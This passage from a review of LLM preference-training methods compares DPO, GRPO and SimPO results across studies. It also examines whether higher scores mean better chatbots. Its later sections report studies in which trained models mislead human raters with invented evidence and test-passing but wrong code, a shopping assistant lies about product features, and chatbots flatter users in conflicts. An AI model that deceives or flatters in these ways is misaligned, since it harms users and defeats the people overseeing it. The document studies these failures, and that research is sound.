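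The researchers ran each algorithm twice, once from the original chat model and once from a copy first fine-tuned on the examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained model with the original in 800 cases, reading every pair of responses in both orders. If its verdict changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie. The paper's win rates exclude ties. The table also gives win rates that count each tie as half a win, calculated from the published counts.

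| Starting point and training | Qwen, without ties | Qwen, ties as half | Gemma, without ties | Gemma, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, then DPO | 46.9% | 48.3% | 47.1% | 48.9% |
| Original, then GRPO | 72.4% | 65.6% | 68.4% | 57.9% |
| Fine-tuned only | 79.0% | 73.9% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 82.0% | 77.1% | 54.2% | 52.7% |
| Fine-tuned, then GRPO | 73.8% | 69.9% | 75.9% | 66.9% |

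On Qwen, DPO scores 25 points lower than GRPO when training starts from the original model, but 8 points higher when it starts from the fine-tuned one. Reporting only one starting point would mislead readers about the other. Little of DPO's 82.0% score can be attributed to DPO itself, since the fine-tuned model already scored 79.0% before that training and the confidence intervals overlap. On Gemma, GRPO scores higher than DPO from both starting points.

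DPO may have done poorly when it started from the original Qwen model partly because it changed that model very little. Of the 800 comparisons, 344 were ties, compared with 122 when DPO started from the fine-tuned model. DPO had 250 update steps, while GRPO had 1,250 at five times the learning rate. Gemma had a further disadvantage because the responses DPO trained it to avoid were written by Qwen, not by Gemma. These training choices could explain much of the gap between the algorithms.

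The reward mattered just as much. The new method also trains with GRPO, but its reward comes from a small classifier that distinguishes the example responses from the policy's own. Starting from the fine-tuned Qwen model, the method reached a win rate of 85.8% when the researchers kept updating the classifier. When they froze the classifier, the policy learned to write longer and longer responses, and the win rate was only 58.1%. Starting from the fine-tuned Gemma model, the method reached 61.8%, well below the 75.9% for GRPO with the simple average of two scores as its reward. All these results come from one random seed and one judge.

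### From 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes with a shared codebase, oxRL, so that differences in software could not favour one algorithm. This single-author study includes about 240 training runs. It mainly measures accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and does not test conversation. It is useful here because it varies model size, unlike the chatbot comparisons above.

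The most surprising results concern SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and training tries to make the preferred response win by a margin γ:

loss = −log σ( β · log π(y_w|x)/|y_w| − β · log π(y_l|x)/|y_l| − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The strict columns count an answer only if it is in the prescribed format, and the flexible column also accepts other formats.

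| Method | 0.5B, strict | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

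By the strict measure, SimPO is the worst of these methods at the three smaller model sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters. Li concludes that rankings on small models don't predict those on larger ones. The 7B models were trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, but this probably doesn't explain the reversal, since LoRA and full training gave nearly the same results at 3 billion parameters.

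How the answers are marked matters more. With flexible marking, SimPO drops from first to fourth of the five methods at 7B, and DPO leads it by four points. Neither way of marking is clearly right. Flexible marking could pick up the wrong number if a model keeps writing after its answer, which may be why SimPO scores lower on it. At 3B, whether training helped depends on the marking. The starting model scored 10.7% with strict marking and 62.9% with flexible marking. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO raised the strict score but lowered the flexible score by nearly 20 points, with the trained models scoring only 41% to 44% on flexible marking.

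SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7B is also within the margin of error for 1,319 problems, which is about 2.7 points without pairing the results by problem. Repeated runs don't make the lead more certain, because most runs with different seeds were copies of one another. Li found and reported the cause, a bug that kept the random seed from reaching the code that shuffles the training data. The 7B results predate the fix. Li repeated the 1.5B experiments after fixing the bug, and SimPO, which had originally scored 43.4%, scored 36.9%, 38.1% and 41.1%.

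SimPO's settings may also have hurt its performance at small sizes. Li set β to 0.1 and the margin γ to 0.5. To reach that margin, the average per-token log-probabilities of the two responses would have to differ by 5, so the preferred response's tokens would typically be e⁵ ≈ 148 times as probable as the rejected one's. A usable model is unlikely to reach that gap, so the loss keeps pushing the two responses' probabilities apart long after the model has learned which response is better.

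Li also compared 20 versions of DPO, including the original, at 1.5 billion parameters with five runs each. None was significantly better than the original, and SimPO was significantly worse. ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term, had the highest average, at 53.9% against 49.8% for the original DPO. The p-value for that difference was 0.013, above the 0.0026 cutoff Li used because the study made 19 comparisons.

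This is a sound way to avoid false discoveries, but it doesn't show that the variants are equally good. Scores vary by about two points between runs, so with such a strict threshold, five runs per variant can reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, not the one point that Li claims. ORPO's lead of four points could easily be real. According to the appendix, 12 of the 20 variants ended all five runs with exactly the same loss, which is hard to reconcile with accuracies that differ from run to run.

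Li ranks the choices a developer can make by their effect on the score: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the type of training, 9 for online versus offline training and 1 for the loss function. The effect of size mostly reflects differences that existed before training, since untrained models score 31% at 1.5B parameters and 76% at 7B. One point is too low for the loss function even in Li's own experiments, where the 20 versions of DPO scored between 38% and 54% and one variant of GRPO collapsed to 5%.

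Most of these differences disappear on other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19 points on GSM8K, but only half a point on the harder problems of MATH and in the average score on three tests of general reasoning. SimPO rose from last on GSM8K to second on MATH, and GRPO fell from first to fourth, but the gaps on MATH are too small for the order to be meaningful.

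### Two claims of a new best result

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO works badly when the reference model strongly favours the wrong responses. In the two-response example, the reference model gives the student a curt reply with probability 0.8. The optimal policy at β = 1 gives the polite reply with probability 0.40, so the curt reply is still more likely. DPO's loss depends on how far the policy has improved on the reference model, so it can also be low while the worse reply is still more likely. The researchers add a margin to the loss that is meant to make the preferred response more likely than the other.

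They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with their constrained version of DPO and nine existing methods, and claim the best results on two chat benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, the constrained version won 25.15% of comparisons and DPO won 24.60%. The 0.55-point lead equals between four and five of the 805 prompts. If each verdict were a plain win or loss, the strongest evidence for the lead would be that the constrained version won five prompts that DPO lost and lost none that DPO won. But two equally good models that differed on five prompts would split them five to none, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

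The choice of margin could account for more than the whole lead over DPO. Yang and colleagues tested seven margins on AlpacaEval 2 itself, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the one used in their main experiments scored best. Among the five values they consider good, the win rate ranged from 26.1% to 28.4%, a spread four times as large as the lead. These figures are not directly comparable with the main results, because the responses in this test were shorter on average.

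The Arena-Hard result is stronger. The constrained version scored 32.6% and DPO scored 28.9%, and their 90% confidence intervals do not overlap. SimPO scored 30.0%, but its interval overlaps with the constrained version's, so the evidence that the constrained version is the new best method is weaker than the evidence that it improves on DPO.

The reward model ArmoRM chose the preferred response in each training pair, and a GPT-4 model judged the results on AlpacaEval, so the comparison isn't circular. But all the methods learned from the same ArmoRM labels, so the ranking may partly reflect how closely each method fits them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that following the preference data more closely can amplify its biases. A method that follows the labels less closely might do better if the labels came from humans or another reward model.

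A further experiment supports the theory more directly. The researchers fine-tuned the starting model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data to damage it, then trained on the rest. DPO won 15.0% to 16.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and the constrained version won 20.5% to 22.9%. The choice of prompts can't explain gaps of 5 to 8 points, but these results don't show how much scores would vary between training runs. The constrained version therefore has a clear advantage when the starting model is bad, and little or none on AlpacaEval when it is good.

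In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) claim that their algorithm, DPPO, clearly outperforms GRPO. DPPO limits how much probability an update moves, whereas PPO and GRPO limit the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. They object to using the ratio because it can block small changes and allow large ones. With ε = 0.2, clipping stops the update if a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 (a ratio of 100) but has no effect if it falls from 0.99 to 0.80 (a ratio of 0.81), even though the second change moves far more probability.

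The argument is convincing, but the main comparison with GRPO used AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Sampling many answers to each problem can reduce the luck in individual answers, but 30 problems are still a small sample of mathematics. Scoring against known answers rules out any help from a shared reward model, but it doesn't show whether DPPO would improve a chatbot trained against a learned reward. In that setting, larger updates to rare tokens might also help the policy find the reward model's errors.

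DPPO's advantage may also depend on the software. Many developers use one program to generate responses and another to compute the updates, and the two can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights. Qi and colleagues found that for rare tokens this mismatch makes the ratio highly unstable, while the amount of probability moved stays steady. Developers whose two programs agree more closely may therefore gain less from switching to DPPO.

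### Which differences recur

The most common finding is that online training outperforms offline DPO. Tang and colleagues and the Meta researchers both found this. GRPO also led DPO by 9 points in Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters and won three of the four comparisons by Wiliński and colleagues. At 0.5 billion parameters, however, GRPO scored slightly lower than DPO at 46 times the cost, which Li attributes to the smaller model writing too few correct solutions to learn from. The other exception was the fine-tuned Qwen model, where DPO trained on GPT-5.1's responses while GRPO had only another model's scores, so the two differed in training signal as well as algorithm.

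*Back to Basics* and the Google study both found that REINFORCE can match or beat PPO without a value model. This doesn't prove that well-tuned PPO is worse, since Xu and colleagues got good results from PPO by tuning it carefully, and the Google sweep didn't vary PPO's main settings.

The ranking of the online algorithms varies between experiments. GRPO did better than online DPO on Google's summaries, slightly worse on the helpful-and-harmless prompts, and about the same in Meta's experiments.

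The rankings of DPO variants are even less consistent. ORPO came first of 20 on Li's maths problems, four points above DPO, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments on AlpacaEval 2 it won only 17.0% of comparisons, while DPO won 24.6%. KTO matched DPO on maths but was seven points behind on AlpacaEval. SimPO was far behind DPO on maths with small models. On AlpacaEval, it was one point behind DPO before length correction and one point ahead afterwards.

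These shifts are large compared with the leads that papers usually report for new algorithms. On Qwen, DPO's win rate rose by 35 points with a different starting model, and a GRPO run lost 28 points when its reward stopped adapting. A developer who already trains online therefore has more to gain from testing the starting model and the reward than from replacing GRPO with DPO or REINFORCE.

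## Does a higher score mean a better chatbot?

A comparison of training algorithms can support four different claims about the winner. In this table, the claims get stronger from top to bottom.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Why the claim above isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm raised its reward | Average reward on new prompts, at a stated KL divergence | – |
| An independent judge prefers the responses | Verdicts on new prompts from a judge that played no part in training | The policy may have exploited errors in the reward |
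| People prefer the responses | Blind comparisons by people who resemble the users | The judge may share the reward's errors or make its own |
| People are better off for having used the chatbot | Outcomes after use, with users assigned to versions at random | People choose before they know the consequences, and may like a response for reasons that don't help them |

Suppose training teaches the chatbot to answer the student with a polished email that invents an illness. The reward rises because the reward model gives finished drafts higher scores. A judge from another company also scores them higher. The student is pleased to have something to send, but has no doctor's note when the professor asks for one.

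### Where the measures agree

A higher score often reflects at least some real improvement in the chatbot. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, training against many of the reward models improved the chatbot's benchmark results. Length-controlled AlpacaEval ranks models in almost the same order as Arena's voters did, though those models differ widely and are therefore easy to rank.

Agreement is weaker for chatbots that differ only in their training. In Frick and colleagues' public vote, the best of the nine DPO-trained chatbots only narrowly beat the original model, and several did no better. In the role-play experiments, people preferred the same chatbot as the language-model judge, but by a smaller margin. A judge's win rate is therefore better evidence of which chatbot people will prefer than of how strongly they will prefer it.

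### What a single response leaves out

Most win rates come from comparing single responses, with one verdict per pair, so a gain in style can hide a loss of accuracy. In the factuality study by Wang, Yang and colleagues, rewarding coverage alone raised Qwen3-4B's win rate on creative writing but more than halved the share of its factual answers that were fully supported.

A win rate also can't detect a loss of variety, because each model answers each prompt only once. Suppose the reference model opens a story in one of ten ways, each with probability 0.1. Nine openings beat the fixed opponent 60% of the time. Readers slightly prefer the tenth, and its reward is 0.5 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it beats each of the others 62% of the time and the opponent 71% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the tenth opening by e⁵ ≈ 148 and uses it in 94% of stories.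 The win rate rises from 61% to 71%, while the chance that two users get the same opening rises from 10% to 89%.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that models trained with RLHF produced much less varied outputs than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, although they handled unfamiliar prompts better. Researchers can check for this loss of variety by sampling several responses to each prompt and measuring how much they differ.

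Errors add up over long conversations. If each reply has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, independently of the others, a conversation with 20 replies is free of serious errors only 36% of the time. Ratings of single replies can also undervalue clarifying questions, as users' thumbs-up ratings do.

### Approval without correctness

People can also approve of an answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this more common. They used two tasks with known answers, so they could measure approval and correctness on the same outputs. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a roughly 5,000-token story and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

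The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests. This imitated the raters, who in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

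Thirty-five raters then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| | Stories, reward from judged arguments | Stories, reward from general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
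| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems can't explain the increase. In the first setting, the raters ended up less accurate than random guessing.

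The models had become more convincing, and the raters did not seem to be trying less hard. They used the full three minutes on the stories with both the original and the trained model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. On the stories, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read but often passed the raters' own tests. One passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

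### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. The training software had cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story. So the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise one. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

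They then repeated the experiment with general preferences, giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When Chandna and colleagues kept the other changes but went back to shortened stories and a reward model that couldn't see them, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on access to the story. But accuracy had fallen during training in their rerun of the original setup, and here it didn't, so the newer model or the added reasoning must also have helped.

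The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programming. They accept that training on users' own feedback can teach a chatbot to mislead, which Carroll had helped to show in the experiments with simulated users. Their only doubt is whether Wen and colleagues showed the same for ordinary training on raters' judgements.

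A second version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting long inputs is common in reinforcement-learning software, and that they hid the story from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long text. The second point is a reasonable defence of hiding the story from the reward model, but it doesn't justify hiding most of it from the policy, since a chatbot that answers questions about a document can normally read it.

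The human results still show that approval can rise without correctness, because the raters accepted more wrong answers. But the story experiments are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. In the corrected run, where both models had access to the story, a reward learned from general preferences raised accuracy by 23 points, which is evidence that preference training can help.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

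A chatbot may also mislead people when it has the right information. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with a shopping assistant that could see a table of each product's features, which the customer could not. They argue that customers who rate a conversation as soon as it ends are rating what they expect to happen:

rating before the outcome = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs

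rating after the outcome = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the actual state of the world

Here s is the state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and U is how well the purchase turns out for the customer. The chatbot can raise the first rating by changing what the customer believes, but this doesn't change the television's resolution.

The researchers set U to 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks a required feature. Otherwise, U is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution and no television in the shop has it. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing and U is 0. If it falsely says that the cheapest television has 8K, the customer buys it expecting a U of 1 but gets −1. The lie therefore scores higher than the truth if the chatbot is scored before the customer learns the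 outcome, but lower if it is scored afterwards.

In training, Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, made a decision and chose the better of two conversations. Under the usual method, immediate feedback, it chose right after the decision. Under the new method, hindsight feedback, it first learned a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement. An inaccurate simulation doesn't reward lies as long as the chatbot's claims don't influence it. When Llama 2 7B was the chatbot, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered the customer's true utility below zero, while training on hindsight feedback raised both.

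Two hundred people then tried assistants that the researchers had made by training Llama 3 8B with DPO. They rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
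| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The 0.05 difference in the first row is well within its standard error of about 0.14. A study with only that row would have found no clear difference between an assistant that left most customers with regrets and one that did not.

The participants saw prepared replies in only ten scenarios, so the results are less certain than a sample of 200 suggests. The task also suits the method unusually well, because the outcome is one fact that the customer can soon check. A simulation for the student's email would have to predict how the professor will react. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

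### What agreeable answers do to users

People who ask for personal advice may never learn that an answer was bad. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about conflicts with other people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 language models posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

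Three experiments with 2,405 people then compared responses that endorsed the user's actions with responses that disapproved of them. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict and read one response. One also varied how human the response sounded, and the other varied whether people thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The agreeable chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. The table shows its effect on seven-point scales, relative to the disapproving responses.

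| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Among participants who had read agreeable responses, 50% apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other person, compared with 75% of the rest. People rated a response lower when they thought it came from an AI system, but the response influenced their judgement just as much.

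A reward based on these quality ratings would favour the agreeable responses. It is less certain that those responses left people worse off, especially in the real conflicts, where some participants may have been right. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral responses as agreement, so some of the difference may come from disapproval.

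*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one of its experiments, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other person's side. This result makes it more likely that disapproval accounts for some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found, although the two studies measured different outcomes and so don't directly contradict each other.

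In another experiment, 500 people had short conversations with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without being told which was which. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the agreeable one. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice, but a simple preference vote doesn't record any of these reasons.

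### Following users for weeks

The largest experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to one of the three kinds of chatbot or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

The agreeable chatbot did better than the neutral one on most measures taken right after a conversation. People felt more understood, felt better and found the conversation more helpful. Their sense of being understood also grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

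They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent about as much time with others and felt no more understood by them. The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so this result needs confirmation. The difference of 0.19 points is also small, but it did not show up in users' ratings of the conversations.

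Other studies of regular use have found little or no effect. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, about 50 people felt no more dependent on chatbots after regular friendly conversations with one than after keeping a journal (2.66 against 2.61). Of the well-being measures, only self-esteem differed significantly. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people who kept using social chatbots and found no significant direct link between how intensively they used them and their later well-being (coefficient −0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.09). The harm described in the paper's full title is indirect, through less contact with other people, and an observational study can't easily establish causation. A review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, concludes that researchers have documented dependency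 and chatbots replacing human contact in some groups, but have not measured how often chatbots cause these problems in the general population.

None of these studies compared chatbots trained with different rewards or algorithms. A trial that did so would need about 16/d² people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. The drop in social satisfaction was 0.20 standard deviations, and detecting a difference of that size would take about 400 people per group. Chatbots trained on the same reward with different algorithms may well differ by much less. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,400 people per group, all followed for weeks. Chai Research's live test was large enough, but it measured engagement, not whether users were better off.
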